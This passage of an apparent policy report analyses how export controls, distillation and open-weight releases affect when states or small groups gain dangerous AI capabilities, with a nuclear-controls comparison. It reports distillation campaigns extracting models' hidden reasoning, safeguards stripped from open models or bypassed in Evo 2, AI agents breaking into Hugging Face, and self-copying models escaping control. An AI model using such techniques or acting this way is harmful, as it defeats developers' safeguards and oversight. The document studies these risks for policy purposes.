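Even so, the amount of text is large. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (pieces of text) per exchange and estimated that the February campaigns produced 150 to 400 billion tokens. At the same rate, the September figures come to 1.9 to 4.8 trillion. By comparison, CNAS cites an estimate that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of example answers to train its reasoning model R1.

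Producing that text would not have taken an enormous amount of compute. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token. If the teacher used 100 billion parameters at a time, a number chosen only for illustration, producing all the text would have taken at most 10^24 FLOP. That is about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and the total was split among five companies. Most of distillation's value probably lies in the quality of the answers, which reflects all the training that went into the teacher, although Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute.

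OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot on 30 September, amid rising tension between Washington and Beijing (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI detected attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning that began on 1 July. The attempts peaked on 24 and 25 July at up to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, and OpenAI had stopped them by 28 July. It linked a core group of these users to Moonshot but was unsure whether everyone involved belonged to the same group. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so the requests at the peak cannot have helped to train that version.

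American officials have supported the developers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot in July of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale. In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in an alert, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

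### Denials and independent tests

Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture, according to The Business Times. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that a Moonshot employee mocked the idea that the company trained a new frontier model in the 15 days between Fable's public release and K3's. This is a good reply to the claim that K3 was distilled mainly from Fable, but a weak one to Anthropic's own account, which is that Moonshot mostly used the older Opus models, starting in May. The Chinese government has called such accusations groundless.

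All the main parties have a stake in whether these accusations are believed. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic supports export controls, which look more effective if Chinese progress depends on American models. Moonshot has a commercial reason to present its success as its own work. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's claims against its account records, and Fox News reports that Anthropic could not say precisely how much the accused developers had gained.

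Independent researchers have looked for traces of Claude in the Chinese models. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a LessWrong post, asked seven models who they were. On 17 July, K3 called itself Claude in four of ten runs, and no other model gave a false identity unprompted. Three days later K3 no longer did so, probably because Moonshot had changed something. In a separate study by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, K3 produced dated version names for Claude that Claude models never use for themselves.

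These results suggest that text from Claude was in K3's training data, but the post says they are not proof of distillation, because the internet is full of AI-generated text. K3 also rarely wrote like Claude, using one of Claude's typical phrases in 11% of answers, compared with 88% for a Claude model. According to The Stack's *Stolen valor*, a separate group of eight researchers from seven institutions published findings that implicated both Kimi and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in obtaining American models' hidden reasoning.

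None of this shows how much compute distillation saved. In February, before Anthropic reported the much larger campaigns, Lambert accepted that the data could meaningfully improve a model's later training, but he doubted that it was crucial or that its effect on the lag would be easy to measure. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-comparison site Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by copying American ones. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot clearly distilled Claude, but that this explains only part of K3's ability, since the model is also very large and its preliminary score fits the existing trend for Chinese models.

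Even the White House's account includes another explanation. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had bought servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used more of them in Thailand. If so, leaks in the chip controls helped produce K3.

### The defences of October

On 12 October, Anthropic announced that new safeguards had reduced the amount of reasoning text that distillers extract from Claude by 90–99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that the figure comes from internal evaluations and that Anthropic does not know how long the safeguards will remain effective.

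A reduction of that size may still leave a useful amount of data. If exchanges fell in the same proportion, 190 million would become 2 to 19 million. The top of that range exceeds the 16 million that Anthropic considered an industrial-scale campaign in February. At Lambert's figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange, even two million exchanges would provide about three times as much text as R1's example answers.

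The best outside evidence that the defences work comes from Reuters, whose unnamed sources said the defences had slowed Z.ai and Moonshot. But according to The Business Times, one of these sources also said that Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. One company's defences therefore protect a capability only if every other company with a comparable model defends it too. Anthropic describes the same problem with cyber skills. It says Z.ai gave up on Fable because of its safeguards, then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, which Z.ai considered less well protected.

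Developers may need to do more than block answers about dangerous subjects. Anthropic says its own research found that a distilled model can help with biological or cyber harms even when the copied exchanges contain little about either, but it gives no figures. Keeping a model private is safer. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which the general public cannot use.

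### Running a released model

Users of an open-weight model don't have to train it, but they still need enough hardware to run it. Most leading models have a mixture-of-experts design, which reduces the computation, but the chips normally still have to hold all the parameters. For example, Thinking Machines' Inkling has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion at a time, according to Dubach's *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*.

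Each parameter of a model takes two bytes of memory at the usual 16-bit precision, or half a byte if the user compresses the model to four bits, which may make it somewhat less accurate. The table gives the minimum number of H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, that can hold each compressed model. Moonshot promised K3's weights for 27 July, and *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that Alibaba has promised to release the weights of its Qwen model.

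| Model | Parameters | Memory at four bits | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 terabytes | 18 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 2.4 trillion | 1.2 terabytes | 15 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 0.5 terabytes | 7 |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 0.49 terabytes | 7 |

In practice, users need somewhat more memory to store the text the model is working on. Even so, a small company or a well-funded criminal group could run any of these models. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, 18 H100s would cost about $1,300 a day. The American rule on remote access allows 750 H100s without a licence, which could hold about 40 copies of K3.

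Serving the public takes far more chips. A few days after K3's launch, Moonshot had to stop accepting new users because it was short of computing power, according to The Insider. A chip shortage can therefore still limit how widely an actor uses a released model.

None of the four models fits on a consumer graphics card. A card with 32 gigabytes can hold about 64 billion parameters at four bits each, and K3 has more than 40 times as many. Individuals with one such card have to wait for a much smaller model with the same ability. Released weights can shorten the wait, because anyone can use the large model to train a smaller one. Models of a given ability are also getting smaller. The Business Times reports Z.ai's claim that its GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models with two to three trillion.

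### The earliest route ends the delay

An actor gets a capability through whichever route is available first. If *T* is the date on which it has the capability, then

T = min(T_training, T_distillation, T_release, T_theft)

A thief who copies a model's parameters gets the original model without training anything, possibly before its developer has announced it. CNAS notes that American companies have invested heavily in preventing such theft, but distillation requires no access to the parameters.

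Suppose that without controls, a state would train a model with a dangerous cyber capability in January 2027, at the same time as the American leader. Controls cut its compute tenfold, and its supply then stays constant. If the compute requirement falls 3.2-fold a year, the state can train the model in January 2029, two years late. If distillation reduced the requirement by another factor of 3.2, the state would have the capability a year sooner, in January 2028.

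An open model may arrive much sooner. If open models stay four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, as the UK's AI Security Institute estimated, and the leader releases its model immediately, a comparable open model appears between May and August 2027:

| Earliest route available to the state | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training | January 2029 | 24 months |
| Its own training with distillation | January 2028 | 12 months |
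| An open model | May–August 2027 | 4–7 months |

The two-year training delay has shrunk to a few months. Cutting the state's compute by another factor of ten would add two years to the figures in the first two rows and nothing to the third.

The estimate of four to seven months comes mainly from 70 tests of narrow cyber skills. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the gap was somewhat longer on simulated multi-step attacks, which are closer to what a state would want. A release is also not certain. If there were a one-in-four chance that nobody published such a model before 2028, and the state otherwise used distillation, the average delay would be about seven months.

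Chip controls can also delay the release of open models, because Chinese companies produce many of the leading ones. If a chip shortage delays a Moonshot or Z.ai model by three months, everyone waiting for that model gets the capability three months later. For a small group that could never train a leading model, this may be the only delay that export controls cause.

### Whether to restrict distillation and releases

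The example supports restricting releases, because without an open model the state would have waited at least a year instead of about half a year. Once a model is released, nobody can recall the copies, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports Anthropic's statement that a US government centre judged Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, able to build complete exploits.

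CNAS also argues for restricting distillation. One Chinese developer's gains from distillation spread because others can freely distil from its model. Using American models to generate data also frees scarce Chinese chips for other work. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved H.R. 8283, which would direct the government to identify and punish unauthorised extraction.

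Opponents can point to defensive uses of open models. The Stack reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 when OpenAI's agents broke into the company in July. Researchers can also study and adapt open models in ways that closed models don't allow. K3 gave customers performance close to Fable's at a much lower cost per task.

Broad limits on distillation would affect legitimate work too. The Allen Institute for AI used other models' outputs to build its open Olmo 3 models, and Kratsios himself defended lawful distillation as important to open innovation. Anthropic's defences already inconvenience ordinary customers. Since 24 September the company has charged for some blocked requests, and some developers have had to change their software, according to Clubic.

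Opponents also doubt that restrictions would work. Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to stop distillation completely while companies sell access to their best models, and that limiting chip sales would have far more effect. The first claim seems right, but partial defences can still slow distillation, especially of capabilities that only one or two well-protected models have.

The extra risk from releasing a model's weights depends on what is already public. Once one open model has a dangerous capability, releasing a second model at the same level barely changes how soon others can get that capability. A rule that restricted the release only of models more capable than any already public would preserve most of the delay while leaving most research and competition unaffected. But an American rule would not bind Moonshot, Alibaba or Z.ai. To postpone the first release of a dangerous capability,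 the United States would need China's agreement or would have to rely on chip controls to slow those companies.

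## Capabilities that need too little compute to be controlled

Some AI systems take so little compute to train that an actor whose chip supply was cut tenfold, or even a thousandfold, would still have enough to train them without distillation or released weights. The set of such systems depends on how low a compute limit governments could enforce.

### Thresholds in law and in a draft treaty

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. For models trained on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. President Trump revoked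 the order in January 2025.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, recommends using these thresholds to pick out models for closer scrutiny, because training compute is only a rough guide to risk. The thresholds were never meant to keep anyone from training a model. Few models exceed them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number of public models above 10^25 FLOP at about 30 in April 2025, with two above 10^26.

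MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), sets much lower limits. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22, and ban any further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a declared facility. By comparison, the American order's reporting rule for large clusters started at 10^20 operations per second (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*), or about 100,000 H100s.

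An owner who stayed just within the treaty's limit could still do a fair amount of training. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s perform this many operations in a year:

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

Scher and colleagues get about 5 × 10^23 by assuming 50% of peak speed and 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast on an H100. The table uses the lower figure.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
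|---|---|---|
| US order, general models (revoked) | 10^26 | 500 years |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | 50 years |
| MIRI draft, ban on new training | 10^24 | 5 years |
| US order, biological models (revoked) | 10^23 | 6 months |
| MIRI draft, ban on further training of existing models | 10^23 | 6 months |
| MIRI draft, approval and monitoring | 10^22 | 18 days |

Under the draft's limits, an undeclared cluster would take years to break the ban on new training, but it could pass the level that requires approval in less than three weeks. Scher and colleagues accept this gap because models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed harmless. The limit on further training is a bigger problem, since the same cluster could break it in six months.

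### The smallest cluster that governments could find

A compute limit does little if governments cannot find the people who break it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into watching declared chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limit falls.

Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly because of their large cooling plants. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do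 better. But an owner who hides a cluster might conceal more than 10,000 chips.

In a year, 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. A government that relied on satellites alone therefore could not enforce a limit much below 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would exceed the EU's threshold in less than ten months.

Enforcing a lower limit requires sales records and the help of the state where the chips are. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, but that would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for, enough for more than 60,000 clusters of 16. Scher and colleagues propose that governments require owners to report their chips, check distributors' records and interview technicians. Even so,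 they are unsure whether inspectors could find clusters of 1,000 chips, and think clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

The enforceable threshold is therefore probably around 10^26 FLOP a year for a hostile state watched from outside, and between 10^24 and 10^25 for one that admits inspectors. Enforcing a threshold of 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year would require almost complete records of who owns which chips. Reducing the largest possible hidden cluster from 10,000 chips to 16 would cut its compute 625-fold. If the compute needed for a capability falls tenfold a year, this reduction would postpone the capability by 2.8 years.

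The thresholds in American export controls are far above the compute these capabilities need. The remote-access rule allows the use of about 750 H100s without a licence, and these can perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year.

### Protein and genome models

Some AI models learn from protein or DNA sequences much as language models learn from text. Biologists use them to design proteins, drugs and genetic changes. Critics worry that someone could also use them to make a pathogen more dangerous.

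ESM3, a family of protein models, comes in three sizes, and anyone can download the smallest. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) states that this version, with 1.4 billion parameters, took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 771 billion tokens. That figure must be far too high, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and a model of this size would have needed only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The same rule gives 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP for the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, so the published figure probably belongs to that one.

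Sixteen H100s could train the small, downloadable version of ESM3 in about 12 days. Guidelines for the EU AI Act treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language. Qureshi and colleagues argue that ESM3 escapes the rules only because it produces proteins instead of language, but the downloadable version also used only about one-fifteenth of the threshold compute.

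Other biological models need more compute. Epoch AI reports that the protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B used six times the American order's threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The largest version of Evo 2, a DNA model, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion DNA letters, which implies roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about ten times what 16 H100s can do in a year, but a cluster of 1,000 H100s could finish the training in two months.

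The case that these models are dangerous rests mostly on argument rather than demonstration. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, but they call these judgements subjective. They also cite Peppin (2025) for the opposite view that current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk. Researchers have used a genome model to design a working virus, but it infects only bacteria.

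Evo 2's developers left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data to limit misuse, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that a non-expert with an AI coding assistant got around this safeguard in a weekend, although it considers the risk of actual misuse most likely low.

More compute may also help these models less than it helps language models. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* reports that experts suspect biological models are limited more by a shortage of data than by a shortage of compute. If so, controls on the most sensitive data could delay a dangerous biological model where chip controls could not. But the post also notes that related organisms share ancestry, so a model might learn much of what it needs from unrestricted data.

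### A laboratory trial with novices

Language models pose a different biological risk, because they might teach laboratory skills to people who lack them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

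Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had the internet but no language models (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but so few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the first group's success rate to the second's runs from about 0.25 to 2.6.

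Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks and were more likely to reach each of 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later pooled analysis of the tasks estimated that the models raised the chance of success on a typical task 1.4-fold, but the range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes 1, which would mean no effect. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

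The trial is the best evidence here that a high score on a biology test need not translate into practical ability, but it has two limits. The models of late 2026 are much more capable than those of mid-2025, so the result may no longer hold. The trial also tested leading models, which took far more compute to train than 16 H100s can provide. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5, a leading model of summer 2025, took about 330 times the compute such a cluster can provide in a year. If the requirement falls tenfold a year, a year-long run on 16 H100s could match GPT-5 from about early 2028. A small group would have little reason to wait, because it could download an open model of similar ability sooner.

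### Forged media, drones and small cyber models

Forged voices and images have already caused harm. In early 2024, criminals used a video call with forged colleagues to steal about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. Such forgeries need little compute. Training Stable Diffusion, an open image generator released in 2022, took about 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, or roughly 7 × 10^22 FLOP at 40% of peak speed. Sixteen H100s could do the same training in four months. Criminals can also download image and voice models that others have already trained.

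Small drones need far less compute. In 2023, an autonomous drone from the University of Zurich beat champion human pilots in races. Its control software trained in under an hour on a single desktop graphics card, which could have performed at most about 10^17 FLOP in that time, a two-millionth of what 16 H100s can perform in a year. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used drones with limited autonomy, which can steer themselves to a target after jamming cuts the pilot's radio link. Large swarms that choose their own targets are still mostly a forecast.

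An attacker could adapt a small open model to a narrow cyberattack task, such as writing deceptive emails or looking for one type of software flaw. Training an eight-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens would take about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, or two hours on 16 H100s. The danger from models this small is less clear. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on leading models, so that attack is not evidence that small models could do the same.

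### How use and further training lower the floor

These figures assume that an actor trains its model from scratch instead of running a released one. MIRI's draft would limit a cluster to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, but a cluster within that limit could hold two copies of Kimi K2 at four bits per parameter.

Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, adds new abilities with a small fraction of the original training compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, an open model, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Fine-tuning it with 1% as much compute would take 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s could provide in under two months. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and released many of them. Scher and colleagues concede that no treaty could stop people from using the models already released. The limit they propose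 on further training would at best prevent large modifications.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concludes that the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold probably includes compute spent on fine-tuning, whereas the US executive order left this unclear. Under either rule, a small group fine-tuning a model on its own chips would go undetected.

Barnett notes that letting a model reason for longer when it is used also weakens training thresholds. But if a model needs a great deal of computation during use to become dangerous, only large clusters could provide it, and governments might already be monitoring those.

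Developers could also get around the limits by training one model across many small clusters that exchange data over the internet. If this were as efficient as training in one place, fifty clusters of 16 H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP in a year. MIRI's draft forbids this, but to enforce the ban, inspectors would have to find clusters that are each small enough to be legal.

### Changes that governments could not undo

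Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He rates four as reversible, six as difficult and five as almost impossible:

- continued algorithmic progress
- new kinds of AI that need much less compute, or models that gain dangerous abilities by running for longer
- the training of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model
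- the release of a model that can copy itself and obtain computing power without human help

The ratings are Barnett's judgement, and he does not estimate how likely each change is. His reasoning is strongest for trained models. A developer that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to other states that every copy was gone, because ordinary training leaves many copies on different chips. A government would then have to control the model's use as well as its training, and inspectors would have to watch far more places because a few chips are enough to run it.

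The obstacles he considers reversible are mostly political, such as a state's refusal to admit inspectors or the influence of AI companies. Governments could still overcome these after a crisis. Widely scattered chips would be harder to deal with, so he recommends keeping chip production concentrated and encouraging small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips. Renting would keep the chips where governments can find them, but it depends on remote access, so governments could not simply ban such access.

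### Where the delay is zero

The table compares each system's training compute with what 16 H100s can do.

| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s | Evidence of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing-drone controller | At most 10^17 | Under a minute | Limited autonomy already used in war |
| Fine-tuned small cyber model | 5 × 10^19 | 2 hours | Mostly argued |
| ESM3, smallest version | 6.5 × 10^21 | 12 days | Argued |
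| Stable Diffusion | 7 × 10^22 | 4 months | Fraud with forged media has occurred |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10^23 | 3 years | Argued |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.1 × 10^24 | 5 years | Argued |
| Evo 2, largest version | 2 × 10^24 | 11 years | Argued |

Export controls would not delay a state like China in training any system in this table, because 750 H100s could train even Evo 2 in about three months. A small group could also train the first four systems, even under MIRI's draft treaty. The last three would be too slow to train on an undeclared cluster, so a treaty that strict could delay a small group that wanted to train something similar, although Evo 2 is already public. Today's export controls do not delay such a group. Training the largest ESM3 would cost about $2.2 million at $3 per chip-hour, and a group that cannot pay this would be no better off without the controls.

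To prevent harm from these systems, governments need to act on something other than chips. A digital design for a pathogen, for example, is harmless until someone makes the DNA, so companies that sell DNA can screen orders. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that reporting rules designed for chatbots trained with very large amounts of compute may do little about biological tools.

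Chip controls can still delay capabilities that need more than about 10^26 FLOP, as long as nobody releases or steals a model that has them. Likely examples are carrying out long cyber operations without human help and automating AI research, which also takes many chips to run at scale. Suppose a leading developer needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP for such a capability, which is 2,500 times what 16 H100s can do in a year. If the requirement falls tenfold a year, an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could start training an equivalent model after about 3.4 years and finish a year later. The wait before training would be about seven years if the requirement fell threefold a year, and about two years if it fell fiftyfold.

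## The historical record: nuclear supplier controls

American chip controls are four years old, too recent to show what happens when denial lasts for decades. Governments have withheld the materials and equipment for nuclear weapons from other states since the 1940s, and scholars have studied how much this slowed the programmes that went ahead anyway.

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and an enrichment plant raises that share to around 90% for a weapon. Most modern plants use gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas fast enough to separate uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant extracts it from the used fuel. Making the material is usually the hardest part of building a first weapon, so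 suppliers have mainly restricted enrichment and reprocessing technology.

### What the suppliers restricted

The United States began blocking centrifuge sales when the machines barely worked. In 1954, Brazil tried to buy some from a West German firm, and American occupation authorities refused to allow the sale, according to documents published by the National Security Archive, a Washington research group. Those centrifuges would have needed many years to enrich enough uranium for a weapon.

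Broader controls followed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Members may export nuclear equipment to states without nuclear weapons only if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect how the buyer uses it. In 1971, a group of supplier states, the Zangger Committee, began to define which goods this rule covered. Its "trigger list" of 1974 included reactors and equipment for enrichment and reprocessing. Selling a listed item triggered inspections, but the committee did not ban the sale.

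In May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The United States, the Soviet Union and five other suppliers responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It included France, which had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In guidelines published in 1978, the group asked members to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, even to buyers that accepted inspections.

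These early rules left out most dual-use goods, such as machine tools, vacuum pumps and high-strength steel, which ordinary factories also need. Iraq bought many of these goods in the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's weapons programme, the group agreed on controls for dual-use goods in 1992. A programme in the 1970s or 1980s therefore faced much weaker controls than one in the late 1990s.

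### Why later programmes took longer

*Botching the Bomb* (Hymans, 2012) summarises the best-known study of how long nuclear programmes took, Hymans's book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*. He counted 17 "dedicated" projects, in which the country's top leaders had clearly committed to building a weapon. For each project that succeeded, he measured the time from its start to the first test or, for Israel and Pakistan, to a usable weapon.

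| Start of project | Projects | Successes by 2012 | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | About 7 years |
| Since 1970 | 10 | 3 | About 17 years |

If chance alone had decided which ten of the 17 projects succeeded, the probability that all seven early ones would be among them was only 0.6%, so the slowdown is probably real. It is surprising because the science became public and the equipment became easier to buy.

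Hymans blames poor management for failed nuclear weapons projects. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France let their scientists make the technical decisions. Most later projects belonged to states with weak institutions, whose leaders interfered. In 1987, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, asked the head of Iraq's centrifuge team how soon the first machine could run. The engineer thought it would take two years but said one, and Kamel gave him 45 days. The expensive rotor cracked on its first test. Lack of money does not explain such failures. Hymans reports in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that the states that failed had considerably higher average incomes when they started than those that succeeded.

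He gives export controls only a small part of the credit for the slowdown, because they became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, about 20 years after it began. This timing is good evidence that controls were not the main cause, but it does not show that they had no effect. Even in the 1970s, suppliers sometimes refused to deliver a complete plant, which could matter more than controlling a long list of parts.

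Management is also hard to measure separately from results, since a failed project tends to look badly run in hindsight. Hibbs (2013), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, reviews the book and accepts that its case histories show good management matters, but he distinguishes this from the book's far more ambitious aim, a general theory of how efficiently states build nuclear weapons. Later research on Iraq and Libya supports part of that theory. War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* explains that both dictators weakened state institutions to protect their own power, which left those institutions less able to run complex technical projects.

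Successful projects since 1970 took about ten years longer on average than earlier ones. That difference reflects every cause of delay, so supplier controls must account for only part of it unless other changes sped the projects up. However, the average leaves out projects that never succeeded, so it cannot show whether controls helped stop any of them.

### Centrifuges and small teams

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, is more pessimistic about controls, arguing that nearly every state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that export controls could block. His evidence comes from the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and from studies that the American and British governments once kept secret. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, he and his colleagues also interviewed technical directors from nearly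 a dozen countries, and concluded that technology had stopped being a real barrier by the end of the 1980s.

According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp found 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with very few technical and human resources. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's estimate that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant able to supply one bomb a year. Such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014 and could run on a single diesel generator.

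American officials had foreseen this. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) includes a report in which Union Carbide, a government contractor, judged that a small secret plant would not be too difficult to build. In 1960, the University of Virginia had issued an unclassified report by Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had helped develop the Soviet centrifuge. The report described a working machine, and copies went abroad. The head of Iraq's centrifuge team later said he got his copy from an Italian on the original distribution list.

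Kemp's critics reply that a state with a working centrifuge still has much to do before it has a working plant. Enrichment is measured in separative work units, and 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, takes about 5,000 of them. Simple centrifuges that perform half a unit a year are easier to make, but a state would need 10,000 of them to produce that much uranium in a year, along with about 30,000 fast-closing valves. It would need only 1,000 centrifuges that perform five units a year, but those require better materials and more precise manufacturing.

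Several programmes struggled with these problems. Sweden worked on centrifuges from 1969 to 1979 without completing a working prototype. Brazil's secret programme took about nine years to open its first plant, in 1988, with around 50 machines that performed poorly, despite help from German experts. Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and Brazil all bought important parts or equipment abroad. States that wanted weapons have usually relied on imports, although Kemp may be right that a state could manage without them.

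Controls can take away the time that these imports save. Centrifuge specialists estimate that a developing state starting from scratch would need about ten years to build its first plant, or seven to ten years with detailed designs and experienced foreign engineers. On these figures, denying a state all such help would delay it by three years at most. The estimate assumes a reasonably competent programme, and Iran took longer than ten years even with help.

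Kemp and Hymans disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kemp accepts that internal weaknesses held back Libya and possibly Iraq, and that barriers to technology can make such weaknesses worse. A badly run programme may lose years when it cannot buy a part that a well-run one can redesign. If so, controls would cause the longest delays in the states least likely to succeed anyway.

### Foreign assistance and second thoughts

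Matthew Kroenig gives outside help a much larger role. He studied "sensitive" nuclear assistance, meaning help with weapon designs, fissile material or the plants that make it, and found that states receiving it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment's *Parsing Hype* (2010), a summary of a discussion with Kroenig and the analyst David Albright, describes states as especially worrisome suppliers because they have expertise and can undermine export controls. This implies that governments gain more by stopping one another from selling whole plants than by trying to intercept individual parts.

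Kemp's cases count against this view, since many countries developed centrifuges with little help. Kroenig's comparison also has a selection problem, because suppliers may prefer to help states that already have capable scientists and strong motives. Whether ordinary civilian cooperation also encourages proliferation is a separate dispute. Matthew Fuhrmann argued that it does, and Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded in *Correspondence*. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, concludes that civilian programmes give states more technical capacity but have political effects that work against proliferation.

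In *Frustration and Delay* (2019), Lisa Langdon Koch proposed a less direct way for controls to work. In her account, controls slow a programme and force it to use worse methods, and the delays lead leaders to reconsider whether they want the weapon. Even a short delay could then help end the programme permanently. Her account also reverses part of Hymans's argument. He thinks leaders lose interest because their programmes are going badly, but controls may be one reason they go badly.

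Sanctions make the effect of supplier controls hard to test. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* finds that American sanctions did little to halt programmes already under way but deterred other states from starting them. The United States adopted this sanctions policy in the same years that suppliers tightened their controls. In a set of reviews by the forum ISSF, one reviewer of a book by Miller warns that this overlap makes it hard to separate the effects of American policy from those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

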